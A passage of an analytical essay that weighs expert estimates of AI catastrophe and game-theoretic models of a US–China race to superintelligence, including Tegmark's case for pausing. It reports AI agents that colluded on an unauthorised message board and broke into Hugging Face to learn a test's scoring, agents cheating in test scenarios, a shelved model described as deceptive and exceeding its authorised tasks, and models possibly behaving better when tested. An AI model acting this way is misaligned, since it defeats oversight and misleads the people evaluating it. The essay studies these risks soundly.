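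Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Tegmark's point that almost any goal would lead a system to preserve itself and gather resources is known as *instrumental convergence*. Only 21% of the experts questioned for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of the term, and the least concerned experts knew the least about safety research. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn about them.

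Newer surveys often concern much milder disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks in late 2025 and gave 18 of them a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean a financial loss of $100 billion. If falls in share prices count, DeepSeek's sudden success caused a loss ten times that size in early 2025.

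In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the general question from the 2023 survey. Their median estimate was 10%, and 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the human answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because they learned from much of the same text, which may well have included the survey.

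### The range of named positions

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would be fatal. Roman Yampolskiy, another safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). One of the main reasons for such confidence is that developers reward a system for what it does without knowing why it does it. Rendall and colleagues, citing Yudkowsky and Soares, explain that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. If only a few of those goals would still be good for people once the system was free to act on them, developers would need luck to end up with one. The argument is weakest in assuming that this would be a matter of luck, since training might favour goals close to the intended one.

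Tegmark seems to belong near this group. But the phrase he used in *The Hopium Wars*, "overwhelmingly likely", could mean 85% or 99%.

A larger group gives figures between 10% and 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, said 10–20% in August 2026. Scribner also reports estimates of around 20% from Musk and 10–25% from Amodei, though Amodei's covers any catastrophic outcome. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, said in September that there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade, but judged the risk from present models to be low. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who gave at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high".

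Others in this camp avoid numbers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

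People who give middling estimates usually do so because confidence in either direction seems unjustified. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it was hard to be extremely sure either that misaligned AI posed a large threat to humanity's survival or that it posed none. Hinton calls all such estimates wild guesses based on gut feeling.

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, agrees that every figure is a guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some sceptics doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, or that the idea is clear enough to worry about. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses once were, without being improbable. Doubts about whether superintelligence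 will arrive make the race less urgent, but they don't lower *q*, the risk if somebody does build it.

Others expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out the right values for itself. Philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would all reach the same moral conclusions, and a machine might understand morality without caring about it. A more practical hope is that engineers would notice misalignment in time to correct it. Their chance of doing so does affect *q*, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence about it.

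### What the misbehaviour of 2026 shows

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

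The break-in is good evidence for one part of the pessimists' case, that training can produce behaviour the developers did not intend. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another company. Hundreds of agents also worked together on the attack, which matters because some plans for controlling AI use one system to watch another.

The break-in is much weaker evidence for the rest of the case. The agents were trying to get information about a test, and METR did not find that they were trying to seize power. People also discovered the break-in and stopped it, so the agents could still be corrected. Scribner notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concluded that systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. A pessimist can reply that correction worked only because the agents were too weak to prevent it. That may be true, but the break-in can't show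 whether it is.

Tests published in December suggest that developers can reduce this kind of behaviour. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the security company Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios in which they could cheat on a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such large differences would be surprising if cheating were an unavoidable result of modern training.

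The low scores are only limited reassurance, because they may partly reflect models that recognise tests and behave better in them. Cheating on a task is also very different from taking over the world, and a method that removes cheating in systems people can supervise might fail on a system that understands its supervisors better than they understand it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

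The incidents and tests are mainly evidence against extreme values of *q*. Present systems break rules to score better on tests, which makes it harder to believe that a superintelligence would do what its makers want by default. The evidence also makes it harder to believe that nothing developers do makes any difference. Values of 10% and 80% are both still consistent with it.

### Do racers cut corners?

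Tegmark's argument also relies on competition making builders less careful, and some of the evidence for this comes from people inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Pachocki signed it, as did Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September. According to Common Dreams, he said that both companies cared more about winning than about protecting the public, and that neither was acting responsibly.

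These people are well placed to know, and those who signed while still employed had little to gain by criticising their own industry. But the statement describes only pressure not to slow down, which is different from a lower standard of safety. Coxon does allege carelessness, though he speaks as a critic who has left.

On the other side, OpenAI has twice accepted delays for the sake of safety. It paused some of its work on frontier models after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios. Then in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), and The Wall Street Journal described the model as more deceptive and said it had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The decision shows that there is a limit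 to how much safety OpenAI will give up for speed.

However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the delay was short. The model then had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have fixed the problem quickly, which would be encouraging, or it may have fixed only what tests can detect. AI companies also have a commercial reason to correct faults that customers would notice, because few businesses want an agent that deceives them, but less reason to spend months looking for faults that appear only in much more powerful systems. OpenAI was also delaying the release of a finished model, whereas a superintelligence might be dangerous inside the laboratory, before anyone decided whether to sell it.

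Nobody has been able to compare these companies with similar ones that face no competition. Most of the evidence is also about American firms racing each other, and a race between countries might be safer or more dangerous. A government could order all its companies to slow down together, but a secret military project might have no customers to satisfy and no employees free to publish a warning.

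Support for slowing AI development appears to have grown among AI researchers since 2023. In that year's survey, Grace and colleagues asked which speed of progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, if any change affected all projects equally. Slightly more chose faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%). By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The surveys asked different people different questions, so some of the apparent change may not be real.

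### Which games these estimates imply

The next table treats each estimate as if it were *q* and assumes that both governments believe it. The payoffs and the thresholds for keeping a mutual pause are the same as before, and *C* is again the loss from catastrophe.

| | Estimate | *C* = 1 (threshold 20%) | *C* = 9 (threshold 4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superforecasters (median)** | 0.38% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
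| **AI researchers, any cause (median)** | 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
| **AI researchers, loss of control (median)** | 10% | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
| **Hinton** | 10–20% | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
| **Amodei** | 10–25% | Either | Trust dilemma |
| **Yampolskiy** | 99.99% | Trust dilemma | Trust dilemma |

Hinton's upper figure is exactly on the 20% threshold. Most of these estimates lie between 5% and 25%, where the severity of catastrophe matters more than the differences between the experts. Most estimates in that range imply a prisoner's dilemma if catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, but all of them imply a trust dilemma if it is nine times as bad. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% would imply a trust dilemma if *C* were above about 104.

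Weak dominance, as in Tegmark's original table, requires *q* to be exactly 100%, which is higher than even Yampolskiy's figure. If joining the race lowers a nation's payoff by 0.05, as in the earlier example, any *q* above 90% is enough. Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and Soares clearly put it above 90%, and Tegmark probably does too, but the typical AI researcher and the heads of AI companies who have given figures are far below that.

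The argument needs much less certainty if each racer's system is a separate danger, the case in which the threshold was one third with *C* at 1. To find it for other values of *C*, suppose that B is racing and its system is safe, since otherwise A's choice makes no difference. If A joins in, it has an even chance of winning with probability 1 − *q* and causes a catastrophe with probability *q*. A should therefore stay out if

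*qC* > (1 − *q*) / 2, which is the same as *q* > 1 / (1 + 2*C*).

The threshold falls to 14% if *C* is 3, and to just over 5% if *C* is 9. With *C* at 9, Hinton's and Amodei's figures would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did, and the median researcher's estimate would almost reach the threshold. So if the second system adds its own risk, people with fairly ordinary views about misalignment could accept Tegmark's conclusion.

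Governments' own views are harder to find out. The nearest evidence comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, which questioned officials and other specialists before the incidents of 2026. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes the respondents. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above their own threshold for pressing ahead to keep the American lead.

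Having such a threshold makes most sense for someone who thinks American restraint would reduce the danger, rather than leave China to build superintelligence anyway. Axios quoted the Treasury's answer to calls for a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". This is a claim about China, so an official could make it while believing almost anything about *q*.

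## Losing to a rival compared with losing control to a machine

A government can think catastrophe is fairly likely and still race if it believes that losing to its rival would be almost as bad. In most of the tables above, losing is worth 0, halfway between a safe win at 1 and catastrophe at −1. Many people who favour racing would give losing a much lower value, because they fear that a dictatorship with a superintelligence might never end.

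### The fear of permanent dictatorship

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this case most fully in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), his essay series on superintelligence. He begins with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology destroyed Iraq's army, then the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive.

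A dictator with that lead could also become impossible to remove. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup, but robots would obey, and near-perfect lie detectors would find dissenters. Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and a permanent regime would leave nobody able to correct its mistakes. This seems the best part of his case, since it would apply even to a dictator who meant well.

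In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and proposes an "entente" strategy to prevent it. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually even its adversaries would be better off accepting that bargain than continuing to compete. Amodei calls the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, but thinks the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely".

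In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" and addressed the objection that nuclear weapons would prevent one. He replied that a country might be able to take over another using only surveillance and propaganda, without creating a clear moment for nuclear retaliation. Fearon's decoys and mobile launchers would not help against this. But the idea that AI propaganda could subdue a whole country is speculative, and Amodei offers it only as a possibility too dangerous to ignore.

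American officials have said less about why defeat would be so bad. Bessent came closest to explaining this in September 2026, when he said that nothing else would matter if China won. Coons fears better weapons and more cyberattacks, which would be a serious setback but not the end of freedom. An essay from the investment firm a16z, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, more bluntly calls Chinese dominance of AI the "single greatest risk".

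People may also fear dictatorship more because they think it is more likely. In a reply to *The Hopium Wars*, Noosphere89 guessed that Amodei would put the chance of eternal authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it, compared with 5–25% for doom. Suppose that racing removed the risk of dictatorship and pausing removed the risk of doom. Racing would then be better if dictatorship were more than half as bad as doom, assuming a 25% chance of doom and a 50% chance of dictatorship, or more than one fifteenth as bad, assuming 5% and 75%.

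Neither choice would remove either danger, and the two probabilities are not independent, because a dictator can't rule the world with a superintelligence that doesn't obey. Someone who thinks 90% of superintelligences would escape control can give a rival at most a 10% chance of using one to dominate everyone. Fear of a rival's victory therefore makes the most sense for people who are fairly optimistic about alignment.

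Suppose that fear makes losing worth −0.9 instead of 0, *q* is 30%, and the other numbers are unchanged. A mutual pause is still worth 0.6 and racing alone 0.4, so the countries are still in a trust dilemma. But pausing while the rival races is now worth −0.93, compared with about −0.27 for a mutual race. A should pause only if it is more than 77% sure that B will pause too, up from 64% when losing was worth 0.

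### Compton's comparison

The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, faced a similar choice during the Second World War because of fears that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote his later remark that it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Extinction is permanent, whereas people can overthrow a tyranny or at least outlive it.

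Compton's actual rule was less absolute. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that Compton said in the same 1959 interview, with the novelist Pearl Buck, that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. Calculations supposedly put it slightly lower. The physicists argued convincingly that the atmosphere would not ignite, but Kent found no probability in their analysis. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, thought Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high.

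We can learn something about Compton's values from his limit, even if the number was invented. If he believed that stopping would raise the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points, a limit of three in a million implies that he considered extinction about 33,000 times as bad as that victory. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI is more than 1,000 times his limit.

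In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States goes ahead because its 10% risk of losing control is less than the 20% chance that China will build superintelligence otherwise. Ranking loss of control as worse than losing to a rival, as Compton did, can reverse that decision. Suppose that China's system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. If the United States stops, there is a 2% chance of catastrophe and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. The United States should go ahead if the two are equally bad, but it should stop if dominance is less than about 44% as bad as catastrophe.

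Compton presented slavery and the risk of extinction as alternatives. This was accurate only if the Nazis would not have tested a bomb themselves. If they had tested one, and the danger had been real, Americans who held back would have risked both. A country that stops work on superintelligence while its rival continues is in the same position, and it can judge catastrophe worse than defeat without learning how to avoid either.

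### Doubts about the winner's advantage

The case for racing also depends on how far ahead the winner would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large leads are hard to keep because catching up tends to be easier than advancing the frontier, and a follower can train its models on the leader's output.

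A follower can also steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose highest level would stop even the best-resourced operations by foreign states. In 2025, they reported that AI companies were generally thought to have reached level two or three. A country about to lose could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He wrote in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories, and that it might steal an automated AI researcher and then reach superintelligence first by taking less care. He treats this as a reason to improve security. But until security improves, an American project that races ahead may also speed up the Chinese one.

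He also warns that a narrow win would probably be a "pyrrhic victory", because neither side could risk slowing down for safety. He contrasts a healthy lead of two years with a dangerous one of two months. Western experts now put the American lead at around six months, which is much closer to the dangerous end of that range.

If the winner can't dominate, winning is worth less and losing is less bad. We might set a safe win at 0.8 and a safe loss at 0.4, on either side of the 0.6 for a mutual pause. Amodei objects that a balance of power would not prevent dictatorship. As in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, several blocs might each be too strong for the others to conquer, while their rulers use AI to repress their own people forever.

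That would be terrible for the people inside those blocs, but it gives other countries a different reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish between racing in a nation's own interest and racing because its victory would be better for the world. A government that cares only about its own security has little to fear from a dictatorship that can't expand. A government that also cares about Chinese citizens has a reason to want to win, but only if it would use its power to free them.

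### Power inside the winning country

A superintelligence that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that it would make a coup much easier for whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services. They compare this to the problem of soldiers who receive illegal orders, which we may want them to refuse. A superintelligence would need to place constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Working out those principles takes public debate as well as engineering, and a fast, secret project allows little public debate.

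Amodei shares this worry. He lists the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first, competitive democracies second and AI companies fourth. He fears that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He proposes that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. But governments would have to enforce this limit on themselves, and Amodei says the safeguards against such abuse are already eroding in some democracies.

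Katzke and Futerman think liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive even an American victory. That seems too confident, because independent courts, opposition parties and a free press give a country more ways to resist a seizure of power. An American victory could still be safer for democracy than a Chinese one, but by less than supporters of racing assume. Suppose half of all safe victories end in a dictatorship at home as bad as losing. If a good victory is worth 1 and losing −0.9, the average value of winning falls to 0.05.

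The table starts from the payoffs of someone who thinks losing is nearly as bad as catastrophe, then applies each reply separately. In each case, A should pause only if its confidence that B will pause is at least the figure shown.

| | Payoffs | *q* = 10% | *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Losing is nearly as bad as catastrophe** | Win 1, lose −0.9, catastrophe −1 | Always race | 77% |
| **Catastrophe is far worse than losing** | Catastrophe −9 | 59% | 20% |
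| **The winner can't dominate** | Win 0.8, lose 0.4 | Always race | 29% |
| **Half of victories end in dictatorship at home** | Win 0.05 | 39% | 28% |

All three replies greatly reduce the trust that A needs when *q* is 30%. When *q* is 10%, doubts about dominance still leave A slightly preferring to race alone, which is worth 0.62, over a mutual pause, which is worth 0.6. The danger of dictatorship at home has a larger effect because it takes away most of the value of winning. Under any of the replies, A would still race if it were certain that B would, because winning is better than losing in every row.

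Tegmark offers another reply, which assigns a higher value to pausing. He uses "tool AI" to mean controllable systems that help with specific goals, such as finding medicines or preventing road deaths. In *The Hopium Wars* he claims that tool AI would enrich both countries by a much greater factor than either could gain by extending its dominance to the whole planet. If so, a mutual pause is worth more than victory, and racing against a rival that has paused is a mistake even when *q* is zero. He probably overstates this, because his comparison leaves out the wealth that an aligned superintelligence could create, and a government that fears domination wants security as well as riches. But he has a point that a pause need not mean stagnation.

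### Judging each choice by its worst outcome

The tables above weight each outcome by its probability. Since nobody knows the probabilities, a government might prefer maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

If the two countries could make a joint pause that neither was able to break, the worst outcome of pausing would be ordinary rivalry and slower progress. Racing can end in catastrophe, so the joint pause is the better choice under maximin. This holds even for people who consider permanent dictatorship worse than extinction, because the pause prevents both.

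Now suppose that A has to choose alone. The worst outcome is catastrophe whether A races or pauses, because B may race and lose control even if A pauses. Maximin therefore gives A no reason to prefer either choice. Comparing the next-worst outcomes doesn't break the tie, since both choices can also end in a safe victory for B. The remaining outcome is a mutual pause if A pauses and victory if A races, so extending the comparison to this outcome would favour racing for anyone who values victory more than a mutual pause.

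That is a poor reason to race, because it leaves out how much A's choice affects the chance of catastrophe. Maximin also takes no account of how likely B is to race. Even a one-in-a-billion chance makes catastrophe a possible result of pausing. A joint pause also loses its advantage under this rule if either country has any chance of cheating undetected, so a strict follower of maximin would see no difference between a treaty with excellent inspectors and no treaty.

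### Kavka and Lackey on nuclear disarmament

During the Cold War, philosophers looked for a better rule than maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. The United States could keep its nuclear weapons and risk nuclear war, or give them up unilaterally and risk Soviet domination. If war was the worse disaster and disarmament would prevent it, maximin favoured disarmament.

In 1980 Gregory Kavka proposed a different rule, the disaster avoidance principle. He argued that when people can rank probabilities and outcomes but can't put reliable numbers on them, and all the possible disasters are about equally bad, it is rational to choose whatever makes disaster of any kind least likely. Kavka thought disarmament was more likely to lead to Soviet domination than deterrence was to lead to nuclear war, so his principle favoured keeping the weapons.

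Applied to superintelligence, the principle counts both catastrophe and a rival's victory as disasters. If *q* is 30% and B is certain to race, disaster is certain if A pauses, with a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 70% chance of defeat. Racing lowers the chance of disaster to 65%, because A wins safely 35% of the time. If *p* is the chance that B will pause, the chance of disaster is 1 − *p* if A pauses and *q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/2 if A races. A should therefore pause if *p* is above 54% when *q* is 30%, or above 82% when *q* is 10%. Katzke and Futerman's example of 10% against 20% follows the same principle, since it counts both disasters equally.

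The analogy fails in two ways. First, Soviet domination and nuclear war were perhaps similar enough in scale for Kavka's principle to apply, since people would have survived either. A superintelligence might kill everyone, in which case Compton's ranking applies and the principle doesn't. Supporters of racing could reply that an AI dictatorship, unlike the Soviet one, might be permanent, which would make the two disasters closer in scale. Second, American disarmament would have ruled out a two-sided nuclear war, but a pause by A does not stop B from causing the catastrophe A was trying to avoid.

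In 1982, Douglas Lackey reached the opposite conclusion from Kavka. He compared the strategies by expected utility, multiplying the harm of each outcome by its probability, and counted harm to everyone, not only to Americans. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence carries a 2% chance of a two-sided war that kills 500 million people, and disarmament carries a 10% chance of a one-sided attack that kills 20 million. The expected death toll is 10 million under deterrence and 2 million under disarmament. With these numbers, disarming unilaterally is better, even though it makes an attack more likely.

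Lackey's method applies to AI, but his conclusion may not, because it depends on disarmament making the worst disaster smaller. A one-sided nuclear attack would kill fewer people than a nuclear exchange. But if B's superintelligence escapes control, it does as much harm to the world whether or not A was racing too.

Lackey's conclusion is more plausible if each racer's system is a separate danger, as when a second racer raised the risk from 30% to 51%. If losing is worth −0.9 and catastrophe −9, pausing against a racing rival is worth −3.33 and joining the race −4.57, so stopping alone is better even though defeat is still very bad. If catastrophe is worth only −1, pausing is worth −0.93 and racing −0.49, so A should race. To reach Lackey's conclusion for AI, one therefore needs a reason to think that a second racer adds to the danger, and a ranking of defeat and catastrophe closer to Compton's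 than to Aschenbrenner's.

### Whether Tegmark argues from the worst case

Tegmark argues mostly from probability in *The Hopium Wars*, though his slogans can sound like maximin. He considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone will find a way to control AGI in time if companies simply continue to scale quickly. He calls a machine takeover the "default outcome" unless someone devises a clever scheme to prevent it, and says the entente strategy is "likely" to end in the overthrow of the American government. Someone arguing purely from the worst case would not need these claims, since even a small chance of takeover would be enough.

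His account of his disagreement with Amodei and Aschenbrenner also fits this reading. He writes that they agree smarter-than-human machines could take over, and differ from him only in predicting that they will keep control. This omits their greater fear of dictatorship, but it makes the dispute about the value of *q*. In response to Amodei's "eternal 1991", he predicts that an "eternal 1984" under a non-human Big Brother is more likely.

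Tegmark comes closer to worst-case reasoning when he discusses regulation. He would require numerical guarantees of safety for building AGI as well as for selling it. He also writes that AGI would not add enough to what tool AI can provide to justify "risking permanent loss of control". He is still weighing risks against benefits, but if there is so little to gain, even a modest risk is too much. A government could accept this argument without sharing his confidence that the race will end in disaster, as long as it believed that its rival would stop too.

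## What the argument says about pausing alone

A government that accepts Tegmark's argument still has to decide what to do if its rival does not. As Tegmark's table showed, a country that stops would still suffer any catastrophe its rival causes. Most countries are already in that position. Brazil and Norway are not racing to build superintelligence, but staying out of the race would not protect them from one built by the United States or China.

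*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that most people who discuss pausing AI want a mutual pause. It quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which mainly asks for a treaty that China would sign too. Few campaigners say that a country can save itself by stopping alone, but a country that couldn't get a treaty might still want to stop if its pause made its rival's superintelligence less dangerous.

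### How much a lone pause must lower the risk

Suppose again that B is certain to race. Let *q*₁ be the probability of catastrophe if both countries race, and *q*₂ the probability if only B does. Let *L* be the value to A if B wins safely, and *W* the extra value to A if A wins safely instead. As before, *p* is A's chance of finishing first if it races, and catastrophe is worth −*C*.

If A pauses, its average payoff is (1 − *q*₂)*L* − *q*₂*C*. If it races, its average payoff is (1 − *q*₁)(*L* + *pW*) − *q*₁*C*. Pausing is therefore better when

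(*q*₁ − *q*₂)(*L* + *C*) > (1 − *q*₁)*pW*.

The left-hand side is what A gains by making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand side is what it gives up, which is its chance of a safe win multiplied by the value of winning. If A's pause leaves the risk unchanged, the left-hand side is zero and A should race at any risk below 100%, as in the earlier table. If the pause lowers the risk, A's choice again depends on how bad a catastrophe would be.

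With *L* = 0, *C* = 1, *W* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, a pause must cut the risk from 50% to below 25%, or from 90% to below 85%. The required cut is smaller when the race is more dangerous, because A gives up less by leaving a race that would probably end in disaster anyway.

The next table shows how low *q*₂ must be under different payoffs. "Never" means that pausing alone would be the worse choice even if it removed the risk completely.

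| Risk if both race | Original payoffs | Catastrophe far worse (*C* = 9) | Losing is bearable (*L* = 0.6, *W* = 0.4) | Losing nearly as bad as catastrophe (*L* = −0.9, *W* = 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | Never | 5% | Never | Never |
| **30%** | Never | 26% | 21% | Never |
| **50%** | 25% | 47% | 44% | Never |
| **90%** | 85% | 89% | 89% | Never |

A government that considers catastrophe far worse than defeat, as Compton did, needs only a small reduction in risk to justify pausing alone. A government that fears a rival's dictatorship almost as much as catastrophe shouldn't pause alone at any of these risks, because preventing a catastrophe would leave it with that dictatorship instead.

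None of this applies to a country that slows down but might still finish first. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing against a racer becomes worthwhile when catastrophe is about nine times as bad as a safe win is good, and that threshold depends on the pausing country having some chance of finishing first.

### What a pause would do to the rival's risk

A pause by A could lower the risk by giving B less reason to hurry. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a large lead uses it to work on safety, and B could do the same if its only serious competitor dropped out. But B would have to believe that A had really stopped and care enough about the danger to use the time well.

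If A is the leader, its pause could also slow B directly. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues for slowing American development even if China does not agree to do the same. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The forecasters estimate that the American lead is roughly four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

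*America First* speculates that coordination among American laboratories might be nearly as effective as a global agreement, and much quicker. This depends on how much of each foreign release derives from what American models can already do, which the essay suggests measuring. Coordination among Chinese laboratories would have less effect on American ones, since American companies presumably copy much less from Chinese ones.

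A could spend the extra time on alignment research and make its rival's project safer by sharing the results. It would have good reason to share them, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

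But alignment researchers may need advanced systems, both to study and to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the arguments for racing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks this was a good reason not to slow down in 2023, when studying the alignment of existing models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers the models of 2026 capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, and thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

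A pause could instead raise the risk by leaving only a less careful builder in the race. If B's system has a 50% chance of causing catastrophe and A's only 30%, as in the earlier example, the risk in an evenly matched race is 40%, and it rises to 50% if A drops out. Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse". If several actors could build a superintelligence and disagree about whether it is safe, the least cautious one decides for everyone.

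The leader might also use up its lead too early. The AI Futures Project would most like to slow down late in an intelligence explosion, when haste is most dangerous and AI systems could contribute most to alignment. A country that had already let its rival catch up might have no time to slow down by then. However, the forecasters think that slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead at that stage, because foreign spies could still steal American models.

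A pause by the leader would probably lower the risk somewhat, because its rival would have to do more of the work itself. It's much less clear that the pause would halve the risk, which is what A needs with the original payoffs if racing carries a 50% risk.

### Tegmark's national standards

Tegmark expects governments to stop their own companies without making this calculation. In *The Hopium Wars* he points out that the United States, China and nearly every other country have safety standards for products such as medicines and aircraft. These countries adopted the standards to protect themselves, not as a favour to other nations, and he wants them to do the same for AI.

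Developers would have to show that they could control a system before releasing it. For AGI that might prove uncontrollable, this requirement would apply to development as well. Companies could go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, the controllable systems that Tegmark favours, as long as it met the requirement. They would have to hold back AGI until it did too, like a drug awaiting approval, and the potential profits would give them a strong incentive to work out how to control it.

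International coordination would come afterwards. Regulators would share what they had learned and harmonise their rules, partly to help exporters. Once the United States and China had each restrained their own companies, they would have a shared interest in pressing other countries to do the same, so that no developer could avoid the rules by moving abroad.

One reader asked what the United States should do if compelling evidence emerged that China wanted AGI as quickly as possible and would not cooperate. Tegmark replied that it was a mistake to think only an agreement would make either country abstain. An American company that built uncontrollable AGI would disempower the American government, and a Chinese company that did so would disempower the Communist Party. This is a good reason to expect China to stop, but it leaves open what the United States should do if China continues.

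The comparison with medicines has the same weakness. Banning an unsafe drug protects a country's patients even if its neighbours allow the drug, but a country that bans AGI is still exposed to AGI built elsewhere because, as Tegmark himself argues, the harm would cross borders. In the formula, a national ban benefits A only if it makes *q*₂ low enough. If the risk is 90% with or without the ban, A gives up a 5% chance of a safe win and gains nothing. If the risk is 100% either way, the ban neither helps nor hurts A.

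Tegmark's proposal works mainly if each government expects the other to impose a ban too. Another reader objected that leaders might accept some chance of losing control to stop the other side taking over, and that a country could regulate consumer products while secretly building AGI for its armed forces. This reader thought the plan could succeed if each side trusted the other to apply its standards everywhere, but that takes international cooperation. It could also succeed if it were common knowledge that AGI was very likely to be uncontrollable, but people were already arguing about that before Tegmark's proposal.

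The objection seems right, though governments could become convinced of the danger. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. Even then, a ban in one country would protect it only if the other country's government were convinced too.

Tool AI may support the proposal better than the appeal to self-interest does. Tegmark notes that today's military AI is tool AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. He expects two countries with powerful but controllable systems to go on deterring each other, as they do now with nuclear weapons. If such systems could also deter a rival that had a superintelligence, losing the race would be less bad. With the payoffs in the table, A would then need its pause to cut a 50% risk only to 44%, rather than to 25%. Fearon and those who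 expect a decisive advantage disagree about whether tools could hold off a superintelligence.

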